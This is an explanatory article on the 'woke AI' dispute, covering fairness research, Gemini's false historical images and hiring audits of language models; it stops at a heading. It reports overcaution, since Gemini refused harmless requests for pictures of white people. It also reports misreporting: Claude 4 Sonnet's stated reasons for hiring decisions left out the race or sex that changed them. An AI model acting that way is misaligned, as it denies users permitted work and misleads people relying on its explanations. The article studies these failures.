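# The "woke AI" controversy and its effect on AI fairness and responsible-AI programmes

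## What AI fairness work is, and how it came to be called "woke"

"Woke AI" is a label that critics, most of them on the American right, apply to AI systems they believe are designed to favour progressive opinions or particular groups of people. It came into wide use in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The label had reached federal policy by July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies may buy. At the signing he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

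Much of what critics object to predates the label "woke". Fairness work is research and engineering meant to find and reduce unjustified differences in how AI systems treat or represent groups of people. Companies and governments usually do this work within a responsible-AI programme, which is the set of teams, rules, tests and reports they use to try to prevent harm from their AI systems. DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is a separate set of policies meant to increase the representation and improve the treatment of disadvantaged groups, though people often conflate it with fairness work in political arguments.

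### What the work consists of

The basic task in AI fairness work is to measure whether a system that sorts people makes more errors for some groups than for others. An engineer splits the system's test results by sex, race or another characteristic and counts each group's errors separately, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. If the gap comes from the data, the engineer may collect the missing cases or correct the labels. If it comes from the decision rule, the engineer may drop an input or move the cut-off score. Generative models, which produce text or images, often don't sort people, so the work concerns how their output depicts and discusses people, for example whether a request for a picture of a doctor always returns a man.

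American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and the distinction recurs throughout the dispute. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A firm's hiring software does this if it subtracts points from applicants because they are women. Disparate impact means worse results for a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. If the software rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, it will turn away more women than men, since more women leave work for a time to raise children. That rule has a disparate impact if the gap has little to do with how well people do the job. The firm can fix this by dropping the rule. If it instead kept the rule and gave every woman a few extra points, that would be disparate treatment of men.

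ChatGPT and its rivals brought a new kind of system into the field, the large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers then shape how the model answers through post-training, which is further training with examples and ratings. A developer can also give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Fairness work and political preferences can both enter at any of these points, and an outsider who sees only the model's answer will have trouble telling them apart.

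Developers had reason to correct discriminatory output. Within days of ChatGPT's release, Steven Piantadosi of the University of California, Berkeley, asked it for a program to determine whether a person should be tortured, and the resulting code returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. The Intercept (2022) then asked for code to identify risky air travellers. The chatbot sometimes declined on the ground that such a program would be discriminatory, but it wrote the code after repeated requests.

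### Two founding findings

Researchers debated how to measure fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but interest then faded. The debate resumed in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score sold by Northpointe that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained two years of the county's scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests.

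ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and looked at 7,214 people over two years. Among defendants with no new arrest in that time, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had received a low score. Overall, 61% of the people marked as likely to reoffend had a new arrest within two years, which ProPublica's main news story, *Machine Bias*, called "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip".

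The same tables also support a defence of the score, because a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for black and white defendants. Of those with the label, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show that the score was racially biased.

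Most of this disagreement is about what fairness means. In ProPublica's sample, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. When two groups differ like this, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both and also produce false alarms and missed reoffenders at the same rates in both. People have to choose between these standards on grounds other than statistics. The arrest figures are also open to question, because arrests depend on what the police do as well as what defendants do. ProPublica cites a 2013 study of a different risk score in which researchers raised this possibility.

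Two years later, in *Gender Shades*, the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether commercial software could tell women's faces from men's. Two widely used collections of test faces would have made a poor test, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. So the researchers gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product got wrong.

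| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The products' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, high enough for a company to have presented them as ready for market. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but more than 60% of each product's errors. Worse photographs from some African parliaments could have explained this, so the researchers checked the South African pictures alone, where pose and lighting were the most consistent, and found the same pattern. As a possible cause, *Gender Shades* suggests that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data. The vendors disclosed nothing about that data.

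All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up study, found that the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Fairness work is rarely less controversial than this, because the errors could be checked and the new versions made fewer of them. COMPAS is a harder case, because equalising one kind of error across groups means giving up another property that people also consider fair.

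### The first charges

Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months of launch. OpenAI had set limits on hateful, violent and adult content, and many of these users soon ran into the chatbot's refusals. An earlier chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, had posted racist messages in 2016 after users taught it to, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

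The investor Marc Andreessen objected almost at once. On December 3, 2022, the day before Piantadosi posted the torture program, he wrote on Twitter: "'AI regulation' = 'AI ethics' = 'AI safety' = 'AI censorship'." Later that month, according to Vice, a user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "turn off the woke settings for GPT". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, replied on December 16: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Fortune, 2023).

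Neither man had given many examples, but the conservative writer Nate Hochman gave several in *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, published in National Review in January 2023. When he asked for a story in which Donald Trump beats Joe Biden in 2020, ChatGPT returned a banner reading "False Election Narrative Prohibited" and wrote that the event had not happened. It did write a story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump. When asked, it blamed voter suppression for Stacey Abrams's defeat in the 2018 race for governor of Georgia, but it declined to blame voter fraud for Trump's defeat. It would write about Trump's corruption but not Biden's. Hochman objected to the double standard, by which he said ChatGPT "polices wrongthink". He did not defend all the ideas he had tried out, and called one of them crazy.

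More prompts circulated in February. ChatGPT declined to write a poem on Trump's positive attributes, on the grounds that it was not programmed for partisan content, and then praised Biden as "a leader with a heart so true", according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023). Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, asked it about a hypothetical case in which only a racial slur would defuse a nuclear bomb. According to Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023), the chatbot answered that the bomb should be left to go off and kill millions. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* quotes Sibarium's summary of the answer, that it is "never morally permissible to utter a racial slur". Musk called the exchange "concerning". Christopher Rufo, an activist known for campaigns against critical race theory and gender identity in schools,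 raised the subject with his half a million Twitter followers. Flux's *Right wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023), a commentary hostile to the campaign, likened it to the pressure that conservatives had earlier put on newspapers and Facebook.

By the end of the month Musk was reportedly assembling a rival laboratory. He posted a picture of "based AI" scaring off "woke AI", using the term conservatives apply approvingly to the opposite of "woke" (Daniel, 2023, *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’*).

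Defenders of fairness work responded quickly but did not always address the complaint. Matthew Gault, in Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*, argued that experts had warned of biased AI for years, and that the well-documented bias was against minorities. He also described ChatGPT's refusals as the result of years of research into reducing that bias. Hochman, replying in National Review (2023), took this as an admission. ChatGPT stated flatly that "Transgender women are women", while 60% of Americans in a May 2022 Pew poll said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman. Hochman granted that no AI system can be neutral on values, and asked for an open, democratic argument about which values to build in. Both writers agreed that efforts to prevent harm had shaped ChatGPT's answers, but they disagreed about whether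 those efforts were legitimate.

Andreessen returned to the subject in June 2023 with an essay of almost 7,000 words. He warned that "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" was trying to control AI, and urged readers not to let the "thought police" suppress it. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, noted that he cited no specific case of AI censorship going too far. He argued by analogy with social media, where he said any system for restricting even terrible content attracts demands for further restriction. In the full text, which the critic Alan Jacobs reproduced with his own notes, Andreessen calls "algorithmic bias" the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. That phrase makes measured error rates, like those in the table above, look like a form of content moderation. He also dismissed professional AI ethicists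 as people "paid to be doomers". But Andreessen had money in AI companies and Musk was preparing to compete with OpenAI, so the financial motives on both sides are a weak guide to who was right.

### Three claims under one label

*ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, a July 2023 essay in the conservative magazine The American Mind, asked what critics meant by "woke". The Daily Mail had printed nine "shocking replies" from ChatGPT, and its headline, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *WokeGPT?*, listed the chatbot's trouble defining a woman, its praise for Democrats and its statement that nuclear weapons are less dangerous than racism. Lists like this mix at least three separate claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

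One claim is that models state falsehoods for ideological reasons, which is what Musk's "in other words, lie" amounts to. Testing it means checking the answers against known facts and then tracing the errors to a developer's choice, such as an instruction or a rule for rating answers, because LLMs also make errors for non-political reasons. The viral prompts hardly test this claim, since a poem in praise of Biden is neither true nor false. The Abrams story comes nearest, but the user had asked for that conclusion. Critics found a much better example a year later in the historical images from Google's Gemini chatbot, and Andreessen, quoted in UnHerd (2024), called the result "100% intentional". The images can establish the error, but establishing intent requires evidence from inside the company. Correction can also make a model's answers more accurate. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation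 League, which had been testing ChatGPT, told CNBC in 2023 that its answers had improved on Holocaust denial, where some had earlier been inaccurate and racist.

A different claim is that models favour some groups of people over others. The useful evidence here is a matched comparison, in which a tester submits the same résumé or moral dilemma many times, changes only the group, and looks for a difference in the results. Sibarium's bomb scenario involves only one kind of slur, so it can't show whether an insult to another group would have drawn a different answer. The Intercept's experiment came closer to a matched comparison because the code added risk points for nationality, and those points counted against a group that fairness work is supposed to protect.

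Hochman had real evidence for one of his claims, that models lean left. ChatGPT refused to write the Trump story on the grounds that the event had not happened, but then wrote the Clinton story, whose event had not happened either. OpenAI arguably had a reason to treat the false claim about 2020 with more care, because many people believed it. But a handful of prompts picked by people looking for bias cannot show how a model behaves in general, particularly when The Intercept could get a refusal and then compliance from the same request. A proper test needs a large, fixed set of questions, each asked many times, and a stated standard for what counts as a neutral answer. Hochman's standard was majority opinion. On the question he chose, Pew had found 54% on his side in 2017 and 60% in 2022, so by that standard the same sentence from ChatGPT would have counted as more slanted in 2022 than in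 2017.

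## How a diversity adjustment produced false pictures in Google's Gemini

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned soldier of Nazi Germany when users asked for historical images. The pictures became the critics' best-known example of "woke AI", and the July 2025 order on federal AI purchases cites them. They resulted from an attempt to correct a real fault in image generators that researchers had been measuring since 2022.

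### The stereotypes Google wanted to avoid

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the job's name. A second AI model labelled the apparent sex and race of each face, and the researchers compared the totals with American labour statistics for 2021. The model labelled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, whereas 56% of real American ones identified as white. It labelled all the pictured flight attendants as women, whereas women made up only a slight majority of real ones.

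The 99% figure depends on software that guesses race from faces, while the labour statistics record how people describe themselves. This difference could change the result by some percentage points, but hardly by 43. Other tests had similar results. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, showed no Black workers for 72% of the occupations tested, and Stable Diffusion showed none for 37%. Specifying a race in the prompt did not always help, since DALL-E 2 drew white people even for "black mail carrier".

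The models' own contribution to the skew is less clear. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion's pictures with its captioned training pictures. Many of those captions mention a person's sex ("a female engineer"), but the test prompts do not. When the researchers counted only captions without such words, the model no longer exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. Much of the skew therefore seems to come from which pictures people put online and how they caption them.

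The bias has also persisted in models released since 2022. *BiasIG* (2026) covers eight image models and finds that all except the oldest draw men and women in fairly balanced numbers but still do badly on racial diversity. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers four generations of Stable Diffusion and finds large distortions even for jobs that men and women hold in nearly equal numbers.

### Correcting the data, the model or the prompt

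Developers can correct the skew in the training data, in the model or in the user's request. They have to correct the data early, before the model is finished. When OpenAI filtered graphic pictures out of the data for DALL-E 2, it found that models trained on the remaining pictures sometimes produced more men and fewer women, so it adjusted the training to compensate. Developers who already have a finished model can train it further on new examples or steer it as it generates a picture. The cheapest method leaves the image model unchanged and uses a program to add words to the user's prompt before the model receives it, usually without telling the user.

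OpenAI used this last method in DALL-E 2. In July 2022 it announced "a new technique" for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or sex, such as "firefighter". In its own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely than before to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the technique worked, but users soon found out.

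According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The system had apparently added a hidden word to the end of the prompt, completing the sentence. OpenAI then confirmed that it added a race and sex to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

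Some of the early objections came from the left. Offert and Phan (2022) wrote in *A Sign That Spells* that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They called the fix self-serving because it hid the model's bias just as the product went on sale. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that the fix was "a sticking plaster".

OpenAI kept the method for DALL-E 3 in October 2023, but this time described it openly. ChatGPT turned each request into a more detailed prompt, following a system prompt that OpenAI had tuned so that vague requests would produce more varied people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) warns that such rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI therefore tested whether the system was adding race and sex to the right prompts.

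### Why the rule works for a doctor and fails for a pope

Suppose a user types "a doctor" into a system with a rule like the one OpenAI described for DALL-E 2. The program detects that the prompt describes a person but gives no race or sex. It picks both at random, in proportion to the world's population, and sends the image model "a doctor, South Asian, female". The picture fits the request, because many doctors are South Asian women and the user did not ask for a particular doctor. Across a hundred such requests, about half the pictures will show women.

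Now the user types "a pope". The program runs the same checks, gets the same answers and sends "a pope, South Asian, female". Every pope has been a man, so the resulting picture is false. The rule treats anything the user didn't specify as open, but "pope" already implies the person's sex, and "a German soldier in 1943" implies a good deal about race. A program that looks only for words such as "woman" or "Asian" will miss these implications.

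The rule needs another check before the random choice to determine whether the request concerns people whose sex or race is a matter of record. This is difficult because the answer can depend on the setting. A doctor in Victorian London would almost always have been a man, but a pope in a science-fiction film could be anyone.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a diversity instruction reduces the historical accuracy of generated pictures. They assembled 756 cases, each a group of people who took part in a historical event, and used a language model to work out from Wikipedia which races or sexes the group had included. Two volunteers checked a sample and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added instruction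 to show diverse people. They scored whether each picture correctly included or omitted each of seven racial categories.

DALL-E 3 was right 64.9% of the time without the instruction and about 56.5% with it. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. Even without the instruction, these models often get historical groups wrong. On average, DALL-E 3's unadjusted pictures already contained about 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record supported, and the instruction raised that to about two. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting and errors by the software that classified the faces may each explain part of the starting figure.

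The same study tested a remedy in which a language model first retrieved facts about the event from Wikipedia and added them to the prompt. With this step, DALL-E 3's score rose to about 69%, higher than its score with no diversity instruction. A developer can therefore vary the demographics of generic figures such as doctors without altering those of historical figures such as popes, but each request needs an extra step.

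### What Gemini drew and what it refused

Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using its image model Imagen 2. The company already knew about stereotypes in generated images. In 2022, its researchers cited concerns about bias and exclusion among their reasons for not releasing a public demonstration of the first Imagen, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN.

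Within three weeks users were posting the pictures of the Founding Fathers, the pope and the German soldier. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced them, so some users may have deliberately tried to get such pictures. But asking for accuracy evidently did not prevent false pictures. Creative Collaboration's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) shows results for a prompt that requested a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king".

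Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reports that Gemini also often blocked requests for pictures of white people. In one case it answered that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race" (Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*).

In another refusal, Gemini would not draw the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, the eight men who started the chip company in 1957, but offered the user a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", according to Know Your Meme. The user had not mentioned any, so some part of the system had almost certainly added those words to the request, much as OpenAI's program had added "black" to the request for a sign.

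On February 21 Google conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark", and the next day it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, defended its aim, writing that Google designed the tool "to reflect our global user base" and would continue to do so for open-ended prompts such as a person walking a dog (Fortune, 2024).

### Google's explanation and what it left out

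Google gave its fullest account on February 23, when Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and begun to refuse harmless prompts.

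The missing exceptions explain the false pictures well, because they are what went wrong in the pope example. Over-caution explains the refusals less well. A model that was too cautious about race in general should have refused "a Black family" about as often as "a white family", yet the complaints were about requests for white people. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", but he gave no refusal rates. Google could have settled the question by publishing a matched test of the two requests.

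Google also did not publish the instructions behind the adjustment. Raghavan's word "tuned" could mean further training of a model, a system prompt or a program that rewrote requests. He gave no results from tests before the launch and did not say who had approved it. OpenAI had disclosed much more about DALL-E 3 four months earlier, including scores for several versions of its rewriting system.

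The most detailed description of Gemini's system comes from *Google's Culture of Fear*, a hostile article by Solana in Pirate Wires that relies on unnamed Google employees. By their account, Gemini passed each picture request to a smaller language model that rewrote it. Google had trained the smaller model on examples produced by another model, which worked from several pages of instructions on diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become a set of prompts for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. One employee estimated that the work took up "probably half of our engineering hours".

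If that account is right, it would help explain why Google switched the feature off instead of patching it. The small model would have learned the rule from examples, so an engineer could not change it by editing a sentence. Examples like the mechanic would also have taught the model to apply the rule to everybody.

### Ideology or a badly tested correction

Critics saw the pictures as a product of Google's politics. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quote former employees who blamed a corporate culture that put DEI ahead of excellence. Andreessen went further, calling the result "100% intentional". Others thought Google had made a reasonable adjustment but tested it badly. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, considered the refusals to draw white people "a bug rather than a policy choice".

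Critics were right that Google varied the people in Gemini's pictures on purpose, as Krawczyk acknowledged during the scandal. Raghavan gave a practical reason, that Gemini's users come from all over the world, but it was still a choice about values. Google could instead have matched the people in its pictures to the workforce of the user's own country, or left the model's output as it was. People can object to that choice even where no picture is false. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a narrower objection. He said he could understand the sentiment for theoretical scenarios, but called it ridiculous for pictures of actual history.

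There is much less evidence that anyone meant to falsify history. Black soldiers in the army of Nazi Germany serve no obvious progressive purpose, and Solana's own sources told him that the Gemini team considered such images offensive to people of colour. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a one-line instruction was enough to make OpenAI's DALL-E 3 draw Founding Fathers of the wrong races. A diversity rule without exceptions is enough to cause this error, even if, as critics might answer, OpenAI shares Google's politics.

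The refusals are better evidence for the critics, because a failure to account for history cannot explain why a model would refuse to draw an ordinary white person living today. Someone may have written a one-sided rule about stereotypes, or the model may have learned one from one-sided examples during tuning. Even in the second case, people at Google chose the examples or the method that produced them.

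Google's co-founder Sergey Brin supported the testing explanation. "We definitely messed up on the image generation", he said at an event in San Francisco, and he mostly blamed "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). But Solana's anonymous sources told him that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they are right, Google knew of the fault and released the product anyway. It may have done so because the team did not mind the results, because the company was rushing to catch up with OpenAI, or because, as Solana concludes, "nobody's in charge". The anonymous accounts are not enough to establish which of these explanations is correct.

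Brin also said of Gemini that "we haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases", and that this was not Google's intention (DP Tribune). He added that other text models, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, would give answers that seem far left if people tested them deeply enough (Quartz). Both sides have used these remarks, but they concern Gemini's written answers, not its pictures. One such answer did not state whether Stalin or libertarians had done more harm. Google knew why Gemini varied the people in its pictures, and researchers have had to test text models for overcorrection separately. Brin was also a major shareholder with a reason to play down intent.

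On the available evidence, Google deliberately favoured variety in the pictures but did not limit its rule for producing it to suitable cases. It is unknown whether anyone who could have stopped the launch saw the false pictures beforehand.

### The return of pictures of people

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo on February 27 that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. In a letter published by Senator Lummis's office, senators asked Pichai about outputs that appeared to "misrepresent objective facts".

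Michigan Public reported that Pichai planned to relaunch the service within weeks, but it took six months. At the end of August 2024, Google began to let Gemini generate pictures of people again, initially for paying subscribers, as it moved Gemini to a newer image model, Imagen 3. Google's image tools now routinely depict people. For example, the showcase for Google's *Nano Banana image generation* includes a portrait of a woman on a magazine cover.

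Pichai's list covered procedures, and he did not say how the repaired tool would distinguish a request for a doctor from a request for a pope. He also did not withdraw Krawczyk's statement that Google would keep varying the people in open-ended requests.

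## Whether language models now favour the groups they were corrected to protect

Some critics of "woke AI" say that developers, in training LLMs not to discriminate against women and minorities, have taught them to discriminate against men and white people. The charge resembles the one against Gemini's pictures. In hiring, such discrimination would be disparate treatment. Researchers have mostly tested the charge in hiring because employers already use LLMs to screen applicants. Several audits have found that LLMs favour women, and one found a preference for Black candidates as well. Others have found the reverse, and none has traced the preference to fairness training.

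### How a paired audit works

In a paired audit, researchers compare the responses to matched job applications, a method borrowed from studies of human employers. In a field experiment published in 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal, and compared the replies. To audit an LLM, the researcher submits each version of the résumé in a fresh conversation and asks whether to interview the candidate.

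Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 résumés, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The model accepts both versions of 300 résumés and rejects both versions of 600. It accepts only the man's version of 30 and only the woman's version of 70. The acceptance rate is then 33% for men and 37% for women, and the four-point gap comes entirely from the 100 résumés on which the answers differ. An LLM's answers also vary at random, so detecting a gap of a point or two takes many pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of thirteen models, uses 48,048 male-female pairs and 24,024 Black-white pairs for each model.

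*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes a résumé with no name as a control, to show whether a gap between two names comes from the model marking one candidate up or the other down. One version of Claude rated a finance résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, so the increase came from having a name at all. One version of ChatGPT raised its rating of a weak résumé only when the name suggested a Black candidate.

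### Realistic hiring prompts

In earlier audits of hiring bias, adding a sentence that told the model not to discriminate removed most of the gap, which suggested that the bias was easy to fix. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such a sentence still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write. Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

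The study used 111 real information technology résumés and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and four smaller models that anyone can download. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages over the four. One instruction ruled out "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups".

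With short prompts, the downloadable models treated Black and white candidates almost identically. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also did better than men, generally by a smaller margin. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same directions.

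Small changes to the prompt could remove the gap or restore it. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either. One of these résumés described about 20 years of military IT work. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". When the candidate was named Todd Baker, Claude rejected him, citing the outdated format and his lack of experience at a modern technology company. An employer who read only the explanations would find both decisions plausible.

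Karvonen and Marks suspected that the gaps came from the text of Meta's careers page, which calls for "as many different voices as we can get". They deleted the passages about diversity and ran the test again, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Hiding names did not solve the problem either. When they replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group, the downloadable models favoured candidates from historically Black Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory.

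The prompts contained no detailed job descriptions, and all the résumés came from one field, so the gaps in real screening could be larger or smaller. But the experiment shows that these models could favour Black and female candidates even when the prompt prohibited it.

### Removing the preference inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information that the instructions had told the models to ignore. As an LLM reads, each of its layers turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can picture as a point in space. The researchers fed each model invented case descriptions that differed in race or sex and averaged the activations for each group. The line from one average to the other gives a direction, *u*, that tracks race, for example. The point halfway between the two groups on that line, *b*, counts as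 neutral. While the model reads a real résumé, a program moves each activation *v* to the neutral point on the line:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*. The program makes the same adjustment for sex and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In the four downloadable models, this cut the gaps to less than one percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all cases. It also reduced the gap between graduates of different colleges, although the researchers had worked out the directions from other cues. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

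With a realistic prompt, the correction also raised the share of candidates that one model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted from 53.5% to 67%. Closing the gap between groups cannot explain the whole increase, since raising one group to the level of another 12 points higher would raise the average by only six points. An employer would need to check that the corrected model still picks good candidates. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so OpenAI could apply it to GPT-4o but its customers could not.

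This correction is fairness work in the ordinary sense, even though the candidates who gained from it, relative to others, were white or male.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used LLMs to write 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions covering 70 professions. Each of 22 models then received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. Every pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so a model that judged only the CVs would pick men and women equally often.

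The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 had a statistically significant preference for women, and women led in all 70 professions, though the lead among carpenters could have been chance. The models compared each pair of CVs twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so a model that preferred the same CV both times picked the man once and the woman once. A share of 56.9% therefore means that, in every 100 pairs, the woman won both times in about 14 more pairs than the man did.

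Stating each candidate's sex in the CV raised the women's share to 58.9%. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label the man received, brought the result back to parity.

The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. When Rozado asked them to score each CV alone, from 1 to 10, women's average lead was negligible and no model had a significant gap. The names seem to have worked mostly as a tie-breaker between CVs of nearly equal quality. Employers face such ties among their finalists, but the experiment does not show that a model would choose a woman over a clearly better man.

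### Why the audits disagree

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that in scores for about 361,000 fictitious résumés, women did better than men, but Black men scored 0.303 points lower than white men. If fairness training had simply tilted models towards the groups it was meant to protect, Black men should have benefited too. The version published in PNAS Nexus in 2025 tested several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks describe the biases in that study as mild, at 1 to 2%. In *AI in hiring*, their own summary for VoxDev, An and colleagues argue that biases of this kind could still affect hundreds of thousands of workers.

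GPT-4o was therefore tested both in a study where Black candidates had an advantage and in one where Black men had a disadvantage. The way the researchers grouped people may explain part of the difference. Karvonen and Marks compared Black candidates with white ones without reporting men and women separately, so a large advantage for Black women could conceal a disadvantage for Black men. The tasks also differed. Models gave scores in one study, and in the other they answered yes or no after being given a page about the company's culture.

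Other audits confirm that results depend on the task. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had models score résumés and rank them, and found that the direction and size of the sex gap depended on the method, the model and the profession. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the largest bias in healthcare. By contrast, The Register (2025) reports a test that found a preference for men. The researchers gave six mid-sized downloadable models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked them to choose between equally qualified male and female candidates.

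The wording of the job advertisement may itself skew the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites work that found that advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this framing when it judged candidates.

The sharpest contrast comes from University of Washington researchers who, according to HR Dive, ran 550 real résumés through AI tools. The tools favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time, and never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. A Brookings article on this kind of screening also highlights discrimination against Black men. The tools the researchers tested were embedding models, not chatbots. Embedding models turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely the lists match. They don't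 usually go through the post-training that shapes a chatbot's answers, so this result is weak evidence about whether that training has overcorrected.

Studies of chatbots that employers might ask for a decision most consistently find a preference for women, while the evidence on race is more mixed. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025, as did Rozado, and newer models have since replaced them. The gap varies so much between prompts that it may be different in the newer models.

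### How many lives for one

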